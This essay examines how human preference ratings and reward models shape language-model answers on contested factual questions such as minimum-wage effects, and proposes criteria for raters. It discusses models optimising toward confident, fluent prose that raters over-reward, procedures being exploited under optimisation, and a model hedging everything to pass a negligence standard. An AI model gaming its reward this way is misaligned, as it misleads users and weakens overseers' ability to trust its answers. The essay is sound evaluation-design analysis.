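# What human raters should reward in model answers on contested factual claims

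## What is a contested factual claim, and how do ratings shape a model's answer to one?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on human judgements of its answers. Usually a rater, a person who judges answers for the developer, reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one. Engineers call this later stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has shaped the style of most widely used chatbots. The method relies on people being better at recognising a good answer than at writing one.

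A contested factual claim is a claim about how the world is, not about what people should value or do, on which informed people or the public disagree. Human ratings are least reliable on these claims. A rater judging an answer about the causes of inflation, for example, often doesn't know what is true and may already have taken a side. The rater still has to pick an answer, and the model learns from that choice.

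### Kinds of contested claim

"Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" is a contested factual question. The answer depends on whether fewer people would have jobs with a rise than without one. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" is also a question of value, because two people can agree on how many jobs would be lost and still disagree about whether higher pay for other workers makes up for those losses.

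In February 2013 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago that polls academic economists, asked its panel a factual question and a value question about raising the federal minimum wage to $9. On the factual question, 34% agreed that the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. On the value question, 47% agreed that the costs were small enough compared with the benefits to make the rise desirable, and 11% disagreed. So at least some economists who would not rule out job losses still favoured the rise. Austan Goolsbee commented on the second question, "Depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how one weighs one person's gain against another's loss. The factual question was also somewhat ambiguous, as two panellists wrote that they had hesitated over the word "noticeably".

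Some factual claims divide the public even though specialists agree. One is that vaccines do not cause autism, and an answer that gave both sides equal room would misreport the state of knowledge. On whether minimum wages cause job losses, specialists themselves disagree, even about what their own literature has found. *Myth or Measurement* (Neumark and Shirley, 2021) documents that some economists write that research has established that there are no job losses, others that the evidence is too mixed for any conclusion, and others that most of it points to losses.

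New methods have not settled whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer studied 138 minimum-wage increases in the United States between 1979 and 2016 and found that the jobs lost below the new minimum were replaced by jobs paying just above it. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran the analysis on almost the same data, changed some of the earlier study's choices, and generally found job losses. The earlier team had divided employment by each state's current population, which hides a loss if people move away when jobs disappear. It had also looked for effects only among jobs paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), a commentary that takes the new paper seriously, puts the average loss at around 1% but raises the possibility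 that employment was already falling in those states before the increases.

Evidence can also be missing rather than conflicting. In 2017, Neumark wrote in *The Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* that past research was "quite uninformative" about the very high minimums then coming into force. When the Clark Center asked its European panel about a $15 federal minimum, Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich replied that labour demand must decline at some point, but "where that point is we do not know".

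Then, in April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Studies of the increase now provide evidence on both sides of a claim that once lacked it. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that employment in the sector was about 3.5% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two government data sources and estimates that pay rose by about 7%. Dube reports the effect on jobs as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in the affected workers' average pay. The estimate is −0.19 with a conventional comparison and −0.04 with one that matches California's earlier path more closely. At a 7% pay rise, those figures mean roughly 1.3%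 and 0.3% fewer jobs.

### Two sample answers

The two invented answers below are similar in length and address whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Answer A is a fluent, confident narrative that doesn't indicate which parts are well supported.

> **Answer A.** No. A higher minimum wage raises workers' pay without taking away their jobs. Since 2013, thirty states have lifted their minimum wage above the federal floor of $7.25, and the job losses that textbooks and politicians had predicted for decades never came. Restaurant workers' pay in those states has pulled ahead of pay elsewhere, and restaurants there have kept hiring at the same pace. Employers had the power to hold wages down, but low pay led to constant turnover. When pay rises, staff stay longer, training costs fall, and a five-dollar burger costs fifteen cents more.

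Answer B is a claim-level analysis, which treats each claim separately and ties it to evidence.

> **Answer B.** Moderate minimum wage increases probably reduce employment a little, on average, but the evidence on large increases conflicts. Most US estimates point to job losses. Neumark and Shirley collected the main estimates from 70 studies and found that 79% were negative and 46% were clearly negative by the usual statistical test. The typical loss is small: across the 72 published studies compared in Dube and Zipperer's *Own-Wage Elasticity* (2024), the median job loss cancelled about 13% of the gain in pay. After California set a $20 minimum wage in fast food, Clemens and colleagues estimated 3.5% fewer jobs, while Dube estimated almost no change. Hours may fall too. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) links large increases to a cut of just under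 one hour a week for inexperienced, less-educated workers. Dozens of studies address the direction and size of the effect on jobs, but the finding on hours comes from one.

The state comparison in Answer A comes from a real paper, Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* (2026). Between 2013 and the years 2023 to 2025, restaurant pay rose 7.7% more in the thirty states than in the twenty that kept the federal minimum, and restaurant jobs per resident rose 0.3% more. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, and Dube notes that the data cannot show effects on hours worked. A writer who drew on other studies could produce an equally smooth answer that opens with "Yes".

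The figures of 79% and 13% in Answer B are compatible. Neumark and Shirley counted how many estimates lie below zero, while Dube and Zipperer measured how far below zero the median estimate lies. The two teams also differed in what they included. Neumark and Shirley asked researchers which estimate best captured their conclusion, and left out results reported only as checks. Dube and Zipperer, whose collection includes Canadian and European studies, accepted only studies that also found a rise in pay, reasoning that a minimum wage that doesn't change anyone's pay can hardly have affected their jobs.

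### How a rating becomes behaviour

A preference pair consists of two model answers and a rater's label for which is better. Many rating screens let the rater record how much better one answer is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Before training, developers usually reduce this rating to "chosen" and "rejected", which also leaves out the rater's reasons. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one. A pair can therefore go into the training data even when both answers are wrong.

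No developer can have a person read every answer that a model writes during training, so the next step is to build a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r, which predicts how highly raters would think of the answer. Most reward models are themselves language models with one extra layer on top. To fit one, engineers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the standard rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

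P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert starts from a simpler form, in which each answer has a positive strength p and A's chance of winning is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the formula above.

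If the reward model scores Answer A at 2 and Answer B at 1, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all the pairs.

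Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a high score alone guarantees nothing about an answer. If a hundred raters judged the pair and 73 chose A, the best-fitting gap would be ln(73/27), again about 1. The gap reflects how the raters split, and it reflects wages, jobs and the quality of the studies only so far as the raters took them into account. A rater who chose A after an hour reading the literature leaves the same label as one who chose it for its rhythm. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of the factors this single number combines: honesty and helpfulness, but also tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the design of the rating screen.

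In the last stage the language model writes answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. The quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward for answers y to questions x. The second is a penalty for drifting from the model as it stood before this stage. D_KL measures how far the output of the new model, π, has moved from that of the old one, π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Raters need not see any of these answers. Raters left to their own judgement often favour confident prose. If the raters mostly preferred answers like A in the preference pairs, the model will move towards A's manner on the minimum wage, and quite possibly on subjects that no rater judged.

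Other training methods change parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. With rubric-based rewards, a person or another model scores each answer against a written list of criteria instead of making an overall comparison.

### The problem of a scoring procedure

Whichever method a developer uses, somebody has to decide what counts as an accurate answer. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, posed this as a separate problem in a request for research, and framed it so that people outside machine learning could work on it. The task is to define a procedure that takes one question and one piece of text and returns a number for factual accuracy. The procedure is designed for a particular setting, such as search snippets or a model's replies, and the questions people bring to it.

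People must be able to carry out the procedure. Different people who follow it should give the same score, except for a few judgement calls that no rule can remove. The procedure also has to give good results when somebody optimises for it, meaning that picking the texts that score highest should do more good than picking texts by a rival procedure.

Hilton wanted raters to agree because inconsistent labels add noise, which hurts training and makes it harder to tell careless raters from careful ones. The condition about optimisation is harder to meet, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit weaknesses in the procedure. Hilton expected every procedure to fail under enough optimisation, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also counted public trust among the results, since people may rely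 more on a text if they understand and accept how it was scored.

Raters can check each claim against reputable sources, but false claims can still pass. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024) responded to Hilton's request by writing several procedures of this kind and then composing false answers designed to pass them. The strictest procedure required the model to give several reputable citations and the evaluator to find another reputable source independently. It still passed the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition, the supposed ability to know events before they happen, exists. The apparent support included an Encyclopaedia Britannica entry, a news article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two books by academics.

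Dunn counted a source as support whenever a reader could reasonably take it that way, but did not measure how often hired raters would make that mistake, so we don't know how large the weakness is. On the minimum wage, at least, checking sources would do little to help a rater choose between a flat yes and a flat no, because the rater can find reputable economists who support either answer.

Hilton also asked who should judge the cases that a procedure leaves ambiguous, because people with different politics often rate the same sensitive statement differently. He preferred to work on procedures first, arguing that most statements are not politically sensitive, that the choice of judges is itself a political question, and that better procedures would make it clearer which judgement calls remain. He was somewhat encouraged by Wikipedia, where clear rules have earned a good deal of trust, and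 suggested that a procedure might hide political markers from the rater.

That order of work is reasonable for most text, but with contested claims the postponed question comes up again almost immediately. A rater who reads the literature as Neumark and Shirley do would mark the sentence "Most of the evidence points to job losses" accurate. But in 2019 scores of economists, including the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton and Peter Diamond, signed a letter stating that the weight of evidence showed little or no negative effect from earlier, modest minimum wage increases. A rater who agreed with the letter would mark the same sentence misleading, and both raters could be following their instructions in good faith.

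## What do raters reward when left to their own judgement?

The two raters in that example know the economics and still disagree. A paid rater usually knows less and works fast. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people £0.60 to check a pair of answers against a list of possible errors. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is enough time to notice an answer's tone, its length and whether it cites anything, but not to read the minimum-wage literature. Each of these features can become a spurious cue, which means it goes with high ratings without making an answer better.

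### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know what a single overall score measures. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies, and collected ratings of 900 answers. The requests were to summarise a news article, describe a product for sale or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people had written the rest. One group of raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error:

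- harmful content
- faulty grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's role, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request, as when a summary changes a fact in the article
- self-contradiction

To see which errors affected the overall scores, the researchers fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts each score as

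score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here e₁ to e₁₀ record whether raters marked each type of error, and each weight w is the number of points by which that error lowers the score. The method penalises large weights, so an error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of zero. Six of the ten types had nonzero weights. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it far less. The other four types hardly ever occurred, so the regression provides little evidence of how raters would treat them.

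Raters may not mind factual errors, or they may not notice them. In a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new answers and added hidden instructions to most of the prompts. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" reply. A third asked for short, simple words, and a fourth for long, technical ones. Raters saw only the answers. An instruction might change how many errors an answer contained, so the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the results for factual errors, excluding refusals.

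| Hidden instruction | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in those answers as in the cautious ones. Inconsistency followed the same pattern, with raters marking it in 2.6% of the assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%.

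The researchers' percentages come from roughly 50 to 60 answers per style, so 24.6% and 12.5% are only about 14 and 6 answers. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. For both reasons, it is uncertain whether assertive answers really were less accurate, but it is much clearer that raters overlooked most of the errors in them.

Raters hired in the same way supplied the regression's error labels. If they missed most factual errors, the regression would underestimate how much such an error lowers the overall score. The small weight means that an overall score carries little information about factual accuracy, but raters may still care about the errors they notice.

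Raters' general impression of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

The study's best-known figure is the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for complexity of language was 0.53. The assertiveness figure probably overstates the reward for tone alone. The raters who measured assertiveness were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good product description should be persuasive. Good answers may also seem more assertive because they are good. The hidden instructions allow a cleaner comparison.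 Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored worst.

But many of the cautious answers were unhelpful. The instruction had also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. Raters had good reason to mark this down. Hosking and colleagues did not test answers like Answer B in the minimum-wage example, which expresses doubt only where the evidence is thin or divided and is quite definite about what the studies found. They did find that one model, Command 52B, scored about as well as the others while being less assertive, so raters don't always demand a confident tone.

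Summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides also rarely involve claims on which informed people disagree. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The researchers who acted as expert checkers knew what result they expected, which is why they call their annotations "not strictly an unbiased set".

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Smooth prose may seem true partly because people tend to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time and the easy-to-read ones somewhat more often.

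Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people more readily believed statements they had encountered before, whether or not they were true. Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants already knew. Before considering any evidence, a rater may therefore find an answer more believable because it retells a familiar story about wages and jobs.

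McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than reworded versions with the same meaning. For example, they rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than a version ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the researchers warned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content, which suggests that such a warning might help raters too.

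These experiments used single sentences, so applying them to whole answers takes some guesswork. The results from Hosking and colleagues agree with them only in part. Raters marked factual errors about equally often in simply worded and technical answers, although the researchers found more in the simple ones. This could mean that easy reading hid mistakes, but the difference is about four answers. Raters also gave technical answers slightly higher quality scores. Technical vocabulary is harder to read, but people may take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

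### Hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges (phrases that express doubt, such as "I think" or "perhaps") and expressions of certainty (such as "I'm certain") in four existing sets of preference pairs. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, texts with neither kind of phrase did best and hedged texts did worst. Raters therefore preferred plain statements, which make up almost all of Answer A, to declarations of certainty.

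The gap of half a percentage point is small, although a reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges heavily. The counts also don't account for whether the hedged answers were correct. If models hedge more when they are wrong, a rater who knows nothing about a topic has some reason to avoid hedged answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But hedging is a weak guide to which answers are wrong, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

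People consider hedges when deciding whether to rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had 25 participants play a trivia game about obscure capital cities, in which they saw only how an answer began and chose whether to rely on it or look the city up. They relied on "I'm certain it's…" and the plain "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

In another version, players saw full answers, learned after each round whether they had decided well, and lost a point for relying on a wrong answer. When hedges reliably marked the wrong answers, players learned within about 20 rounds to follow them almost perfectly. When the early rounds included five confident wrong answers, players' scores stayed lower even after the answers became reliable. Five needlessly hedged correct answers did not lower scores lastingly. Raters seldom have the reason these players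 had to value honest doubt, since they usually lose nothing by choosing a confident false answer and may never find out that it was false.

People also find it hard to tell a justified hedge from an unjustified one. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers first placed hedges only on an AI partner's mistakes. People's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct contributions barely changed. When the AI system chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged when it was right, and acceptance of those correct contributions fell from 87% to 49%. The effects of this second design were not statistically significant overall, so the size of that drop is uncertain. A rater who reacted the same way would mark down both justified and unjustified hedges.

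The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers similar trivia questions in English and in a second language. Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely, so these phrases convey less doubt. Ratings of hedged English answers may therefore be a poor guide to how Japanese readers would rate the translations.

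Hedges that match a model's confidence can help readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that adjusting the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The trivia experiments used questions with known answers, where a hedge means that the model may not know the answer. On a contested claim, a hedge can instead describe the evidence. "I'm not sure whether minimum wages reduce employment" and "studies of large increases disagree" both express doubt, but only the second gives the reader information about the research. It is still unclear whether raters treat them differently.

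### Citations

Readers can follow citations to help them judge an answer's accuracy, but they don't always do so. In a review of controlled experiments, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied this outside the laboratory. They built a public website where a user asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and votes for one. In seven weeks they gathered more than 12,000 votes. To separate the influence of different features, they extended the formula that connects scores to choices:

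P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Here r is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, d is the normalized difference between the two answers on a feature such as length, and γ is the weight of that feature in users' votes. If two models are equally strong and γ is 0.29, an answer that leads by one unit on the feature has a 57% chance of winning.

Users rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. For about 780 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, and those that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

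Some of the irrelevant citations led to a page on a neighbouring topic or to a source that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. A user would have to open the page and read it carefully to notice. Voters also favoured answers with more citations in general, most strongly when users had asked for analysis. That category includes requests to weigh different perspectives and combine material from many sources, so it is probably the closest to contested questions.

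Answers that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer votes, and those that cited social media or community sites slightly more. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough, so users don't necessarily prefer unreliable sources.

Researchers voted differently on *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature. It started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. In a sample of 3,000 votes, citations that supported the claim counted in an answer's favour (coefficient 0.155), and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim counted against it (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered. When a second expert judged the same pair of answers, the two experts agreed 82% of the time overall and 78%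 in the humanities and social sciences, which include economics.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, leaving out ties. They separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, measured as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different sources give a diversity of 2. Three citations to one source and one to another give about 0.81. The analysis used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates an average effect while letting it vary between pairs of models, subjects and types of question. It also took account of each answer's length and of how much it contained that the other answer did not.

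Researchers preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. An answer whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one with a standard deviation more citations was 3.5 points less likely. The diversity estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 3.51 points. Hou and colleagues found associations in the same directions in ResearchQA, a separate dataset with only 169 usable comparisons. Raters there also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, which anyone can spot without opening a source.

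The table compares the three analyses. The first two columns show coefficients from the extended formula, and the last shows changes in the chance of winning.

| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 | not tested |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones | not tested |
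| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 | −3.5 points |
| Diversity of sources | not tested | not tested | +1.8 points |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 | no clear effect |

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference between the first two columns. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it doesn't support the claim, while a member of the public would have to look it up.

But the tasks also differed. On the public site, each model ran its own search, so an answer with more citations may have been better because it drew on a wider search. One model won 64% of its contests with a large search setting and 58% with a medium one. On the scientific site, both models worked from the same retrieved passages and the organisers removed bold type and bullet points, which left fewer ways for a weak answer to look thorough.

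Part of the contrast may also be statistical, because Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. If researchers strongly disliked contradictions and ignored irrelevant citations, the combined coefficient would still be negative. Their figure is therefore not directly comparable to the 0.27 from the public site.

A similar point may explain why the number of citations has a slightly positive effect in one analysis of the scientific votes and a negative one in the other. An answer with more citations usually draws on more sources, which researchers like. Once the regression accounts for source diversity, the remaining effect of the number of citations comes largely from citing the same few sources repeatedly. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether citations supported their claims, so their reanalysis does not test the finding that researchers reward correct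 attribution.

All three analyses are correlational. A direct test of the effect of expertise would have researchers and members of the public rate the same answers, with some citations swapped for irrelevant ones.

### How strong is the evidence for each bias?

The preference for longer answers is the best documented, at least among the general public. Zhao and colleagues list length coefficients of 0.25 to 0.33 from three public voting sites, roughly twice their figure for researchers. Hosking and colleagues found that paid raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful material. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* reports that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate. The evidence on researchers is mixed,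 as length had no clear effect in the reanalysis of the scientific votes but a large positive effect in the 169 comparisons from ResearchQA.

There is good experimental evidence that an assertive tone hides factual errors from paid raters without specialist knowledge. It comes from one study of older models on uncontroversial tasks, and nobody has shown that specialists are equally susceptible. Preference data and experiments on reliance both provide evidence of a bias against hedging, but the effect in the preference data is small and may partly reflect real differences in accuracy. The findings that the public is indifferent to whether a cited source is relevant and that the researchers prefer correct attribution each come from a single dataset.

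None of these studies looked at contested claims separately, and the biases they found don't all favor the same kind of answer. A general user might prefer Answer A on the minimum wage because it doesn't hedge, or Answer B because it cites five studies. If the public votes are a guide, citing five irrelevant studies might earn Answer B almost as much credit.

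## What should a good answer to a contested question do?

Answer B should earn credit for its five studies only if those studies support its claims. That is one of six criteria that raters could apply to any answer on a contested question. A good answer:

- separates claims from one another, and facts from values
- ties each claim to evidence and indicates how strong that evidence is
- matches its confidence to the evidence
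- reports serious disagreement in proportion
- omits nothing that would change the conclusion
- gives a bottom line where the evidence allows one

Medical guideline panels, climate scientists, intelligence analysts and Wikipedia editors also have to report on questions they can't settle themselves. Raters can borrow much from their rules for doing so.

### Separate claims, and facts from values

Answer A combines several claims. Its claim about restaurant hiring rests on Dube's comparison of states, but it gives no evidence for the extra fifteen cents on a burger. A reader who finds the hiring claim convincing will probably accept the price claim too. A rater who gives the whole paragraph one mark can likewise credit the price claim because of the evidence for the hiring claim.

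GRADE, a system that medical guideline panels use to judge research, guards against this by having reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately. The evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks can be rated strong while the evidence about its side effects is rated weak. For minimum wages, reviewers would separately rate the evidence about effects on jobs, hours and prices.

Panels also separate the certainty of the evidence from the strength of their recommendation, which depends partly on costs and on what patients value. An answer about whether to raise the minimum wage can likewise estimate the job losses first and then treat the choice as a separate question of value. An answer that doesn't separate the two can present a value judgement as a research finding.

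### Tie each claim to evidence

Reviewers who use GRADE rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large. They can lower it for five reasons, which are applied to minimum wages in the table.

| Reason for less certainty | Example |
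|---|---|
| Risk of bias | States that raise their minimum wage may differ in other ways from states that don't |
| Inconsistency | Clemens and colleagues and Dube reached different estimates for California |
| Indirectness | Studies of moderate increases are a weak guide to a $20 minimum |
| Imprecision | Dube's 0.3% rise in restaurant jobs has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points |
| Publication bias | Journals may prefer studies that find a clear effect |

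Raters can ask about the same five problems, but GRADE's labels don't transfer as well. Governments don't assign minimum wages at random, so nearly all of this research would start with a rating of "low." Seventy studies of jobs and a single study of hours might end up with much the same label. An answer is more useful if it describes the evidence itself, as Answer B does when it contrasts dozens of studies with one.

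This criterion keeps raters from rewarding citations that don't support an answer's claims. The public voters described in the last section rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so a rater should at least open the source behind an answer's main claim.

### Match confidence to the evidence

An answer can be too confident, but it can also hedge so evenly that readers can't tell its strong claims from its weak ones. GRADE's guidance on wording helps with both problems. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" something when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. Answer B follows this pattern in its claims that increases "probably reduce employment a little" and that hours "may fall too". Applied strictly, GRADE would allow only "may" for the employment claim as well.

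The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, distinguishes confidence from probability. It rates confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees, and uses a different set of phrases for the probability of an outcome. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) similarly forbids US intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. But the IPCC and the US intelligence community attach different numbers to the same probability words.

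| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's probability phrases, such as "very likely", to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase.

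Raters have some reason to reward numbers where research provides them. But nobody has a well-founded percentage for the chance that a $20 minimum wage would eliminate many jobs, and inventing one would be worse than saying plainly that the estimates conflict.

### Report disagreement in proportion

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Wikipedia's rule on due weight is meant to prevent this by requiring editors to represent significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, however popular they are with the public. Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, suggested that a majority view should be easy to find in standard reference works, and that a significant minority view should have prominent supporters whom an editor can easily name. He added that a view held by only a tiny minority doesn't belong in the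 main article.

Accurate numbers alone may not prevent false balance. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Koehler showed participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. An answer that reports a lopsided split and then gives each side a paragraph could have the same effect.

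How divided the minimum wage debate looks depends on whether one counts estimates or economists. Most of the estimates that Neumark and Shirley collected pointed to job losses, but about as many economists disagreed as agreed with the factual statement in the Clark Center's 2013 poll. An answer could honestly use either measure, as long as it states which it is using. "Most experts agree" would be misleading here, and a rater should mark it down.

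### Omit nothing decisive, and give a bottom line

An answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. Answer A compares restaurant hiring without mentioning that the data can't show changes in hours, and it leaves out all the studies that found job losses. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and to point out the assumptions their conclusions depend on.

No answer can include everything, so raters need a way to decide which omissions matter. They could imagine the reader learning the missing fact later. If the reader would then change their mind, or feel much less sure, the answer should have included it.

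Answer B nearly fails this test. It reports that Dube estimated almost no change in California's fast-food jobs, but that fits only the smaller of Dube's two estimates. The larger implies a loss of about 1.3%. The studies still disagree, but by less than Answer B suggests.

A good answer should state a conclusion, because a list of studies alone leaves the reader to work out what they show together, which is the hardest part. ICD 203 requires analysts to put their main message first and not to avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong. Sometimes the right conclusion is that nobody knows, as with the effects of a $20 minimum wage before California introduced one.

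### Negligent falsehoods and failures of truth-seeking

Some statements are bad enough that a rater can reject them without weighing all six criteria. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

The standard applies to what a system writes, whatever it believes. Evans and colleagues argued that it is hard to establish what an AI system believes, or even what "believing" means for one. A rule against insincere statements would also allow a system to repeat a convenient falsehood it had come to believe. They also rejected a standard based on harm because evaluators would have to trace a statement's effects long after the system made it.

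The minimum wage is one of their examples. Where evaluators can't settle a question, they might treat "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent, but accept a cautious version that acknowledges disagreement. Answer A's flat "No" would fail this standard. The standard also rises as systems improve, so a negligent claim is less excusable from a model that can search the web for literature reviews than from a model from 2021.

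Avoiding negligence works better as a minimum standard than as a goal. If raters accept any sufficiently cautious statement, a model can pass by hedging everything. Raters would also have to agree on which questions are unsettled, but people with strong views often deny that the other side has a reasonable case. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could take over the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda.

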